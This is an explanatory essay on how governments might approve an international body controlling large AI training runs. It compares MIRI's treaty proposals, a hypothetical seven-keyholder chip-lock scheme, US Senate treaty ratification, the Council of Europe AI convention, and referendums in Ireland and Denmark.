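# Referendums, treaty ratification and citizens' assemblies as ways of approving AI governance institutions

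## The decision to be approved and the ways of approving it

Companies build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, through training runs, which are calculations performed on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A compute control scheme requires anyone who wants to start a very large training run to get permission from a designated body, and uses technical locks to back up its rules. No international body of this kind exists. Governments that wanted one would have to decide whether to approve it by ratifying a treaty in their legislatures, holding a referendum, turning to a citizens' assembly, or passing an ordinary law.

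*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs came out for a slower pace of development within nine hours on a single Saturday in September 2026. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan 2026) describes a ladder of international agreements that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had sketched. It rises from a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, through testing of models before release and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, to a general slowing or pause. The upper rungs would probably be unenforceable without some way to monitor and stop large training runs. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the same reporters that the necessary coordination was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere,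 objected instead that the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies".

### Why computing power

Computing power is easier to regulate than training data, algorithms or finished models, which are easy to copy and hard to count. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that outsiders can detect a big training run because it needs buildings and a great deal of electricity, that governments can stop a buyer from getting advanced chips, and that the number of operations gives a rough measure of how capable the resulting system will be. Chip production is also concentrated in very few companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers, while each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting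 states, controls has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, which is late if the model turns out to be dangerous or if someone steals it. So regulators use the size of the training run as a stand-in for the risk. The European Union's AI Act already does this in a mild form by placing extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Belfield acknowledges that the approach assumes progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of computation.

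Locks built into the chips are the less certain part. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that would block certain very large runs unless one or more authorities had signed a cryptographic licence. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving each chip a fixed budget of operations, after which its owner would have to apply for more. Ansari considers inspections, export controls and cutting off cloud customers usable now. Reliable metering inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely, so an early scheme would rely on inspectors and paperwork.

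### Two versions from one institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, wrote *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Member states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, report those between 10²² and 10²⁴ before they start, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

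To enforce the limits, states would have to bring every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full capacity, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer hiding below the cluster limit would make little progress. The ban is severe, because between 50 and 100 existing models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The public would therefore be approving a body that begins by banning frontier development.

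An International Superintelligence Agency would administer the treaty. Every member state would have one vote in a yearly conference. An Executive Council of 15 would oversee the technical staff, with five seats for the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten for states that the conference elects for two years. The Director-General, who heads the staff, could change the FLOP thresholds or the cluster limit immediately, without a vote, if delay would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of Council members present and voting approved it. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could approve a new threshold for every state in the treaty. In its notes, MIRI defends the arrangement as fast but concedes that world leaders may hesitate to give technical experts so much power.

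*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), also from MIRI, keeps the draft treaty's thresholds but changes who is in charge. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, which may admit others. Both must agree to every new policy, and either can veto the technical body. The paper drops the yearly conference of all members. The draft treaty lets a medium-sized run go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend the period, whereas the later paper requires American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve the run in writing before it starts. The Director-General keeps the power to make emergency changes for 30 days, after which either government can undo them.

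Scher and colleagues argue that the fewer the parties who must agree to an amendment, the quicker the scheme can adapt. That is true as long as the two members agree, but a two-member council is also the easiest kind to deadlock. The first text gives a Brazilian voter's government a vote in the conference and a chance of a Council seat, while the second gives it neither unless the United States and China invite it in. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their plan is missing and that the plan opens some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course opens more.

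### Seven keyholders: an invented example

Both texts are complicated, so here is a simpler, invented scheme to reason with. Seven keyholders oversee the world's largest AI data centres. A keyholder is a person, state or office whose consent a developer needs before using controlled computing power. To start a training run above a set threshold, a developer applies to all seven, and the chips will not start until five have signed.

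The run can go ahead if two keyholders refuse, but three refusals stop it. Someone who wants to push a dangerous run through must therefore win over five keyholders, while someone who wants to hold back a competitor needs only three. In the MIRI paper, the corresponding numbers are two and one. No such system is ready for use today. Ansari found no prototype of joint cryptographic approval, and lists among the open questions who would choose the signatories and what should happen when one of them does not answer.

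### What exactly would people be approving?

"Do you approve of the scheme?" sounds like one question. It contains at least three, and a sensible person could answer them differently.

The broadest part of the decision is whether very large training runs should need anyone's permission at all. Polls can cover this part most easily, because it takes one sentence to ask.

Who holds the keys also matters. Gomez objected to the choice of rule-makers, and someone can share that objection while wanting strict rules. In its notes, MIRI anticipates the same worry among governments, which might not trust the new agency to act independently of its most powerful members. In the invented scheme, giving the keys to seven national governments, seven judges or seven company executives would create three quite different institutions, even with identical locks.

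The least visible question is how far the body may change its own rules. A fixed threshold on computation becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, after four years a developer could stay just under the threshold and still build a model that would have needed 81 times as much computation when voters approved the threshold. Someone therefore has to be able to lower it. The MIRI paper also proposes restricting research, partly to slow this trend, but that requires discretion too, because someone has to decide which research to restrict. If any five of the seven keyholders may reset the threshold, a public that votes for the original number is in practice also voting to accept the judgement of any five keyholders from then on. Emergency changes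 make approval harder still, because they take effect before anybody can vote on them.

### Four routes

Ratification is the formal step by which a state binds itself to a treaty it has signed, usually after a vote in its legislature. The Council of Europe's AI convention depends on ratification. Legislators mostly accept or reject a text that negotiators have already settled, so they decide all three questions together. Often a state must also pass a domestic law before the treaty binds companies. The United States, for example, followed its ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention with an implementing act in 1998.

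A referendum puts the proposal to the whole electorate. A government can call one, a constitution can require one, and in some places citizens can force one by collecting signatures. The result may be binding or advisory. Some rules require a supermajority (a set share of the vote above one half) or a quorum (a minimum turnout). A quorum can make not voting the best tactic for opponents. Another problem is second-order voting, where people use the ballot to judge the government or some other matter instead of the question in front of them.

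A citizens' assembly is a body of ordinary people who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers select them by lot (sortition), usually balancing the draw so that age, sex, region and other traits match the population. Members have time to study the difficult question about rule changes, which few referendum voters would do. But an assembly normally only recommends, so approval has to come through one of the other routes.

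Ordinary law is the simplest route. A legislature creates the body with the same majority it would need for any other bill, and a later legislature can abolish it the same way. Belfield describes how oversight might grow in stages. Companies would first have to notify their government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The public would not face a yes-or-no choice at any stage.

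### Three outcomes, and how to recognise them

The best result is durable acceptance, meaning that the institution survives changes of government, keeps its powers, and is obeyed even by those who opposed it. Their obedience depends on losers' consent, the willingness of people who voted against an outcome to treat it as binding. Examples would be a party that fought the scheme but leaves its budget and powers alone after taking office, or a developer that lobbied against the seven keyholders but still applies to them and shelves its training run after three refuse. The American executive order of October 2023 that required developers to report very large training runs lacked durable acceptance. Congress had never voted on it, and a new administration revoked it in January 2025, after 15 months.

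Backlash is organised opposition provoked by the institution or by the way it was approved. Its signs are fairly public and include repeal campaigns, lawsuits, parties that promise to withdraw, and developers who move their chips to countries outside the scheme. The cause matters because people who dislike the limits will want them loosened, whereas people who feel that nobody asked them may accept the same limits after a vote.

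Capture is harder to see. It happens when an interested party steers the approval process, or the resulting body, to its own ends. It can begin early, in the wording of a ballot question or the choice of experts who address an assembly. Later signs might be keyholders who take jobs at the firms they judged, exemptions that match one company's lobbying papers, or repeated refusals of newcomers. A captured body can also last because the powerful interests it serves defend it, so survival alone is weak evidence of durable acceptance.

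### "Strong public buy-in"

The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes public approval a condition for developing superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, launched the statement in October 2025, and it has drawn 71,390 signatures. The statement is only one sentence long and does not specify how buy-in would be measured, in which countries, or who would declare the condition met.

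Public buy-in is a condition for lifting the ban but not for imposing it. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues present their proposed agreement as what this ban could look like in practice. The conditions they suggest for ending the restrictions cover the science, misuse and proliferation, and possibly problems such as unemployment, but they do not include a public vote.

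Polls are the obvious measure, and they show how many readings the phrase allows. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports the institute's own American survey, in which 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited the survey to claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, a figure that seems to count everyone who did not pick the status quo. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll from a year later that also found 64%, but for the view that AI is developing "too fast". Neither finding shows who people would trust to control the technology. If 64% were a share of votes, it would meet a three-fifths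 supermajority requirement but not a two-thirds one.

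## The case for ratification by elected legislatures

The United States also needs two thirds of its senators to agree before it can join a treaty. The Senate is therefore probably the hardest legislature for a compute control scheme to get past, and a serious scheme could hardly avoid it, because most of the leading AI companies are American. Supporters of ratification see this difficulty as an advantage, because they want a body with power over the largest training runs to satisfy elected representatives who have read its rules and whom voters can remove.

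### From signature to entry into force

A treaty becomes binding in stages. Negotiators settle a text and governments sign it, which shows support but usually doesn't bind them. After getting approval at home, each government ratifies the treaty by lodging a formal document with whoever keeps the treaty's records. A treaty with many members typically takes effect, or "enters into force", only when a set number of states have ratified it. Some treaties never enter into force.

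In the United States the president ratifies treaties, but needs the Senate's consent and may still decide not to ratify after receiving it. The Congressional Research Service's guide *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) lists the steps. The president sends the treaty to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can recommend it, oppose it or do nothing. Unlike a bill, a pending treaty stays with the Senate from one Congress to the next. If it reaches the full Senate, a simple majority can change the text or attach conditions, but final approval requires two thirds of the senators present and voting. If all 100 senators vote, 51 can attach a condition, but 67 must then accept the treaty with that condition in it.

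American law reserves the word "treaty" for agreements that go through this process. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, cites an estimate that more than 90% of the country's international agreements are executive agreements instead. For a congressional-executive agreement, both houses of Congress pass an ordinary law authorising the deal, sometimes before the president has negotiated it. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) this way in 1993, with a Senate vote of 61 to 38, five votes short of what a treaty would have needed. For a sole executive agreement, the president relies on constitutional powers alone, as Richard Nixon did for the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War.

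Courts have never set a test for which international agreements must be treaties, so it is unclear what form a compute control scheme would take. When opponents of NAFTA sued, a federal appeals court called the issue a political question and declined to decide it. Past practice is mixed. Presidents have usually submitted arms control agreements as treaties, and when the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it declared that it would consider agreements limiting American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. A 1961 law also allows approval by an act of Congress, which is how the first American-Soviet limits on strategic offensive weapons passed in 1972. A scheme that capped military training runs would look like arms control, while one that licensed commercial data centres would look more like trade regulation. The State Department's criteria also include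 the risk to the nation as a whole and the agreement's intended duration, which favour a treaty here, and the need for speed, which favours an executive agreement.

### Getting the inspectors through the door

If the president ratified a treaty and the owner of a data centre in Virginia refused to let inspectors in, the treaty alone would probably not help them. As Mulligan explains, some treaty provisions become enforceable in American courts on ratification, but others need a further law. Lower courts have found that provisions that spend public money need one, and have suggested that provisions creating crimes do too. Congress would therefore have to pass a law that gives inspectors access, punishes unlicensed training runs and funds the American share of the agency's costs. If it did not, the United States would still be bound internationally and could be in default.

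A strong practical argument for starting with the legislature is that its consent will be needed anyway, and its members can work out the details that a yes-or-no referendum question leaves out. To implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress made possession of the banned weapons a crime and set out how inspectors could get a warrant if an owner refused them entry. A sole executive agreement is weakest here, because a president cannot create new crimes. In a congressional-executive agreement, the same law can approve the deal and make it enforceable.

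Under the treaty route, the House of Representatives votes on the implementing law but not on joining. Whether the House must pass that law has been disputed since 1796, when James Madison argued that it was free to deliberate and refuse, and Alexander Hamilton that the treaty already bound the nation. A body created by treaty could therefore win 67 votes in the Senate and still have no enforceable powers inside the United States.

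Legislators can also bargain, which voters in a referendum cannot. Opponents who dislike the proposed keyholders can demand a different method of appointment in exchange for their vote, and those who worry about emergency changes to the threshold can insist that the changes lapse sooner. Opponents who win concessions have a reason to accept the result, so bargaining may produce some of the losers' consent that a durable institution needs. It may also weaken the institution, and the Senate's record has examples of both outcomes.

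### Bargaining at two tables

The need for approval at home also changes the negotiations abroad. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) describes a head of government as playing at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with domestic interests. He calls the agreements that could win approval at home the "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

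Two hypothetical countries, A and B, are negotiating how many surprise inspections a year each must accept at its data centres. Ninety of A's 100 legislators would vote for a treaty with no inspections, and each added inspection loses one vote. B does not trust A, so its legislature insists on a minimum number.

| Approval rule in country A | Most inspections A can approve | Possible deals if B insists on at least 15 | Possible deals if B insists on at least 30 |
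|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (51 votes) | 39 | 15 to 39 | 30 to 39 |
| Two thirds (67 votes) | 23 | 15 to 23 | None |

If B insists on at least 15 inspections and the negotiators split the difference, A accepts 27 under majority rule but only 19 under the two-thirds rule. A's negotiator does better under the two-thirds rule because they can truthfully say that the legislature would never accept more. If B insists on at least 30, the two-thirds rule makes a deal impossible.

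American negotiators have used the need for Senate approval as leverage. During the talks over the Panama Canal, Putnam notes, the Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the result. The Senate approved the two treaties in 1978 with 68 votes each. Senators had added a condition allowing American forces to act inside Panama to reopen the canal, and it nearly led the Panamanian government to reject the whole arrangement. In Putnam's model, any change made during domestic ratification counts as a rejection until the other side agrees to it.

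Putnam also distinguishes a government that breaks its word by choice from one that meant to keep it but lost the vote at home, and he argues that fear of the second can prevent cooperation just as much as fear of the first. An American president proposing a treaty on AI chips that needed two-thirds of the Senate would face this problem. China's formal approval would come from the Standing Committee of its National People's Congress, which the Communist Party controls, so the Chinese side would have much less reason to worry about its own legislature than about the Senate. Putnam's term "ratification" covers China's process too, because he means any domestic decision, democratic or not, that a deal must pass.

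His main example is more hopeful. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to free its oil prices. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy but was losing the argument, and foreign pressure helped it to win. A treaty might give similar help to officials in Washington or Beijing who already favour limits on training runs.

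In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), the political scientist Lisa Martin argued that involving legislatures makes a state's promises more credible, contrary to the usual view that they get in the way of diplomacy. A legislature that has taken part from the start has shown its preferences, so other governments can see in advance whether it will pass the necessary laws. An executive that goes around its legislature may sign more quickly, but its partners have to guess what will happen when existing funding or legislation expires. Her argument fits the case of the American reporting rule for large training runs, which one president imposed by executive order in 2023 and the next revoked.

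Part of this effect may be selection, because governments prefer to submit agreements that are already popular. The Senate's consent also binds a president less than it seems to. Senators approved the treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking the Senate.

### How the Senate has treated comparable bodies

Five earlier votes, each on an international organisation or a system of inspections, give some idea of what a compute treaty would face.

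| Agreement | Date of vote | For and against | Needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations (Treaty of Versailles, final vote) | 19 March 1920 | 49 to 35 | 56 |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 18 June 1957 | 67 to 19 | 58 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 24 April 1997 | 74 to 26 | 67 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 13 October 1999 | 48 to 51 | 66 |
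| New START (limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons) | 22 December 2010 | 71 to 26 | 65 |

Most senators were willing to join the League on some terms, but the treaty failed because they and President Woodrow Wilson could not agree on those terms. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader, had assembled a majority for a list of reservations, chiefly that the United States need not defend other members unless Congress agreed. Wilson refused them. In November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty with the reservations, by 39 to 55, and then without them, by 38 to 53. When the version with reservations came back in March 1920, 23 Democrats voted against it, mostly out of loyalty to Wilson. It would have passed if seven of them had switched sides.

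The vote on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material, went much better. The Senate approved the agency's statute on the condition that the government submit any later amendment for the Senate's approval. If senators refused an amendment that the agency adopted anyway, the United States would leave. A Senate that wanted the same control over AI could demand a vote whenever an AI agency lowered its compute limit for training runs. That would answer the worry about giving discretion to a few keyholders, but it would remove most of the speed that MIRI's draft treaty gets from letting its Director-General act first.

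The US Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention. One forbade inspectors to send samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories for analysis. The law that Congress passed the next year let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Legislators could attach similar conditions to an AI treaty, such as a ban on taking chip records out of the country, and other governments could copy each exemption. But the conditions helped win over sceptics, and 29 Republicans voted for the convention. The deadline also helped, since the convention was due to enter into force five days after the vote with or without the United States.

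New START needed Republican votes too, and got 13 after the administration promised to modernise the nuclear weapons complex. The test ban treaty had no such bargain. After two years of inaction, Senate leaders agreed to hold a vote at less than two weeks' notice. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small secret explosions, and a compute treaty would face similar doubts about hidden clusters of chips. The test ban treaty has never entered into force, because not all of the 44 states that must ratify it have done so. Its monitoring stations still operate, under a preparatory body that was meant to be temporary.

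Of the five, only the League had a majority and lost because of the two-thirds rule. The test ban would have failed under majority rule as well. But five votes are a small sample, and they leave out the treaties on which the Senate never voted. The Convention on the Law of the Sea, whose seabed authority decides who may mine the deep ocean floor, reached the Senate in 1994. That authority is arguably the closest parallel to an agency that licenses training runs. The Foreign Relations Committee recommended the convention in 2004 and again in 2007, but the United States did not join because nobody brought it to the Senate floor for a vote.

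### Thirty-four senators

When all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. Every state has two senators, so the 17 least populous states, from Wyoming to Mississippi, have enough senators to do this. At the 2020 census those states had 24.6 million of the country's 331 million inhabitants. In theory, senators representing 7.4% of Americans could keep the country out of a compute treaty that every other senator supported.

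The senators of the 17 smallest states would be an unlikely alliance. Those states include Vermont, Hawaii and Rhode Island as well as Idaho and the Dakotas, and after the 2024 elections their senators divided into 21 Republicans and 13 who sat with the Democrats. Party matters much more than state size in such votes. The 34 senators of the 17 largest states, who represent about 70% of the population, could also block a treaty. A real blocking group would represent a share of the population somewhere between those of the smallest and largest states. Ordinary legislation has the same problem, because 41 senators can stop most bills by refusing to end debate. A treaty needs 67 votes rather than 60.

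Defenders of the two-thirds rule add that a compute agency will have to operate under both parties, so it should start with support from both. This is a good argument against creating the agency on a narrow vote, but it is weaker if delay is dangerous, because blocking a treaty leaves training runs as they were. Someone who fears a badly designed agency more than uncontrolled AI has reason to prefer the two-thirds rule, while someone who fears uncontrolled AI more has reason to prefer a majority in both houses.

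### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The European Union (EU) has already ratified an AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed that day. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its official record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May, 20 months after signature.

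No one else has ratified the convention, as far as the public record shows. Albania became the 21st signatory in June, and in late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed 21 signatories and one ratification. Some websites have nevertheless reported ratification as complete. Werner (2024) wrote in an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* that the convention had enough ratifications to take effect that November, and counted the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. The United Kingdom and Norway have only signed, and France is not on the Dutch list because the EU signed for its members.

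The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Four more are needed, and the convention would then enter into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. If all four came in December 2026, that would be 1 April 2027.

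The European Parliament approved the convention by more than four to one, so parliamentary opposition does not explain the delay. The EU could move early because its AI Act already covered much of the same ground. When it ratified, the EU declared that it would use the act to apply the convention to private companies. Switzerland did not yet have the necessary laws when its government decided in February 2025 to ratify. The CADE Project's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reported that public consultation on the changes to Swiss law would begin only by the end of 2026. This is slow, but it means Switzerland should have its domestic rules ready when the treaty binds it.

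The convention also requires much less of governments than a compute control scheme would. It leaves out national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, and does not apply to research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most frontier training runs would fall outside it. Members can leave with three months' notice, and no amendment takes effect until every member has accepted it. This amendment rule would be hard to combine with a computing threshold that has to fall as algorithms improve. One member's refusal could block a change to the threshold, much as lost referendums in France and the Netherlands stopped the EU's constitutional treaty in 2005.

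## The case for a vote of the whole electorate

In 2005, French and Dutch voters rejected a treaty, signed by their governments, that would have moved power to European institutions. Supporters of referendums see nothing wrong with this, because the governments held that power on loan from voters. The argument for putting a compute control scheme to the whole electorate starts from the same idea.

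### Power on loan

The English philosopher John Locke made the classic argument in section 141 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that people who set up a legislature authorise it "only to make laws, and not to make legislators", so its members cannot hand their lawmaking power to anyone else. Locke did not propose a referendum, but later supporters of popular votes did, reasoning that if the original grant does not cover a lasting transfer of power, only the people who made the grant can approve such a transfer.

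Parliaments nevertheless routinely give rule-making powers to regulators without a referendum. The usual reply is that a parliament has not really given those powers away, because it can take them back with an ordinary vote. The consent argument therefore applies best to transfers that are hard to reverse, and technical locks could make this one unusually hard to reverse. A country that left the seven-keyholder scheme could quickly repeal its own law, but unless someone had planned for its departure, the chips in its data centres would still need five signatures to start a large run.

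A. V. Dicey, the constitutional lawyer who began arguing for a British referendum in 1890, worried more about party majorities. A party that won one election could use its seats in the House of Commons to make a permanent change that most voters opposed. He was thinking of self-government for Ireland, which he opposed. Dicey wanted voters to be able to veto such a change after Parliament had passed it. The two-thirds rule in the US Senate guards against the same danger by requiring votes from both parties. Dicey's veto needs only a simple majority of voters, but party whips cannot discipline them.

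The modern argument is that a referendum helps secure losers' consent, the willingness of the losing side to accept the result. When a legislature creates a body, opponents can say that legislators followed party orders, or that nobody mentioned the plan at the last election. Those complaints are hard to make after a referendum, though the losers can still attack the wording, the campaign spending or a low turnout. They may also doubt that the government will respect a result it dislikes. Irish voters have had some reason to, because their government held second referendums after they rejected the Nice and Lisbon treaties.

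### Ireland: the people as guardians

Irish judges have turned something close to Locke's principle into law. To change the Irish constitution, both houses of parliament must pass a bill, and a simple majority must then approve it in a referendum. Cahill (2023), in *The Crotty case and EU Treaty Referendums in Ireland*, counts 41 such referendums between 1937 and 2023.

In 1986 the twelve members of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, agreed a treaty called the Single European Act. It let ministers decide more matters by majority vote and committed members to coordinate their foreign policies. The Irish government planned to ratify it with parliament's approval alone. Raymond Crotty, an economist who opposed Irish membership, went to court, and on Christmas Eve he won a temporary order blocking ratification.

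In *Crotty v. An Taoiseach* (1987), the Supreme Court of Ireland treated the two parts of the treaty differently. All five judges accepted the new voting rules. They reasoned that Irish voters had agreed in 1972 to join a developing community, so the state could accept later amendments that did not "alter the essential scope or objectives" of what voters had approved. On foreign policy, the court ruled for Crotty by three to two. Justice Brian Walsh held that neither government nor parliament could transfer its powers to other bodies unless the constitution expressly allowed it. Justice Anthony Hederman, whom Cahill quotes, called the organs of the state "guardians of these powers – not the disposers of them". Chief Justice Thomas Finlay dissented, partly because the treaty only obliged Ireland to listen and consult, and gave no other state a right to override it.

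Walsh also explained why the court had to act before ratification. If Ireland ratified the treaty without a referendum that its constitution required, the treaty would still bind the country internationally.

Suppose that Ireland, which has many data centres, wanted to join the invented scheme and hold one of the seven keys. Five other keyholders could approve a training run in Ireland that the Irish government opposed, and three could refuse one that it wanted. This power is much closer to the right of override that Finlay found missing from the 1986 treaty, so Ireland would probably need a referendum.

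A referendum would only probably be required, because later judges have not applied Crotty to every agreement. In 2012 the Supreme Court decided by six to one that Ireland could join the eurozone's rescue fund without a referendum. In 2022 a majority found that ratifying the EU's trade agreement with Canada would be unconstitutional unless parliament first changed other legislation. According to The Irish Times' *Sinn Féin MEP sues Government over EU-Canada trade deal law* (2026), Lynn Boylan, a member of the European Parliament, has since challenged an act passed this year. She had earlier criticised the deal for letting big businesses sue the state. A government that wanted to avoid a vote on AI could leave final decisions to an Irish regulator, but then the scheme would hardly bind Ireland.

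Ireland's record on European treaties fits poorly with the claim about losers. Voters rejected the EU's Treaty of Nice in 2001 and its Treaty of Lisbon in 2008. Both times the government negotiated with its EU partners, held a second referendum and won, but no Irish government has held a second vote on a European treaty after winning the first.

### Denmark: five sixths or the people

Section 20 of the Danish constitution lets parliament, the Folketing, delegate state powers to international authorities if five sixths of its members, or 150 of 179, agree. *The Danish Lisbon Judgment*, a commentary on a 2013 court case, explains that when a bill has an ordinary majority but fewer than 150 votes, the government can drop it or put it to the electorate. Thirty Danish members therefore cannot stop such a bill if the government is willing to hold a referendum, whereas 34 American senators can stop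 a treaty.

The Danish rule for counting the votes favours approval. To reject the bill, opponents need a majority of those voting and at least 30% of everyone entitled to vote. At a turnout of 50%, they need 60% of the votes. At 40% they need 75%, and if fewer than 30% of the electorate turn out, the bill passes even if every vote is against it. Where there is a quorum, opponents can usually help defeat a proposal by staying at home, but under this rule staying at home helps the bill pass.

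Section 20 also limits the delegation itself, allowing it only to an extent that a statute lays down. The Danish Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that parliament cannot leave an international organisation to define its own powers. A statute could probably let the seven keyholders change the compute threshold for a stated purpose, but it could not let them decide what else should need their permission.

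### The Unified Patent Court

Voters have rarely had to judge a technical body, and the Unified Patent Court is the nearest precedent. It gives companies one place to settle patent disputes, and its rulings bind the 18 EU states that now participate. A minister told the Irish parliament that joining requires a constitutional amendment because the agreement moves jurisdiction from Irish courts to an international one (Oireachtas, 2023). Denmark needed either 150 votes in parliament or a referendum to join.

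The Danish government did not want a referendum. According to Wolters Kluwer's *May 2014 date set for Danish referendum on UPC*, it hoped for some time that the right-wing Danish People's Party would change its mind. Votes from a far-left party would also have been enough, but neither party gave way. The law firm CMS's *Unified Patent Court Agreement* reports that opposition members wanted new migration rules or a referendum on the euro in return for their support. Bargaining is one of the advantages of the legislative route, but these demands had nothing to do with patents, and the referendum let the government refuse them.

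On 25 May 2014, the day of the European elections, 1,388,561 Danes voted for the court and 831,229 against, or 62.55% to 37.45%, according to IFES, an election organisation. Turnout was 55.8%. About a third of the electorate voted yes and a fifth voted no, so opponents would have needed roughly 400,000 more votes to reach 30%. Bristows' *Danish referendum paves way for ratification* (2014), a note from another law firm, called the outcome "almost inevitable" under these rules. The vote approved the court, but anyone who takes the consent argument seriously should find the support of a third of the electorate a little weak.

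Ireland signed the agreement more than a decade ago but has not ratified it. The government planned a referendum for 7 June 2024, alongside local and European elections. In the Oireachtas (2024) debates that spring, a minister reported that members of the lower house unanimously supported joining. Then, in March, voters heavily defeated two unrelated amendments on family and care, and The Irish Times' *Doubt over whether June referendum will go ahead* (2024) reported that "lessons learned" from those defeats were weighing on the government.

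On 16 April 2024, the Irish government postponed its referendum on the Unified Patent Court. In the Department of Enterprise's *Government defers date for referendum on a Unified Patent Court* (2024), the minister, Peter Burke, said that many people were unfamiliar with the court and that the elections might crowd out the debate. He told the Oireachtas that seven weeks was too little time to discuss an "important but technical question".

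More time has not produced much discussion. The Irish Times' *Moves to revive referendum on joining EU patent court* (2025) reported that the government was still committed to a vote but had not decided when to hold it. The American Chamber of Commerce Ireland had surveyed its member companies, the sort of firms that might use the court, and 58% of those that replied were neutral. It had promised a webinar that had not taken place. In September 2025 the government left the court out of its action plan on competitiveness, and Lewis Silkin's *Ireland's UPC referendum likely delayed again* (2025) described a vote that October as highly unlikely. The government does not seem to have set a new date since.

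An AI body would attract far more interest than a patent court, so voter ignorance might be less of a problem. But although Irish voters can reject a proposal in a referendum, the constitution gives them no way to make the government hold one. A government that fears losing can delay the vote, which keeps the country outside the body in the meantime.

### Who calls the vote

Much depends on who can start a referendum. In Switzerland, 50,000 citizens can force a vote on a new federal law, or on a treaty that takes the country into an international organisation, by signing a petition within 100 days. The Irish and Danish constitutions require a vote in set circumstances, though each government chooses the date.

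Cheneval and el-Wakil (2018), in *The Institutional Design of Referendums*, argue that popular votes can help democracy when citizens launch them and the result is legally binding. An advisory vote that a government calls for its own reasons meets neither condition. It also looks the most open to abuse, because the government chooses the question, the date and whether to obey the result. Singh (2025) models such votes as a game in which politicians use them for political gain, and the politicians' popularity and control of the agenda shape the outcome. Democracy International (2026), which campaigns for more direct democracy, concludes that referendums held after coups in Gabon and Guinea entrenched military rule.

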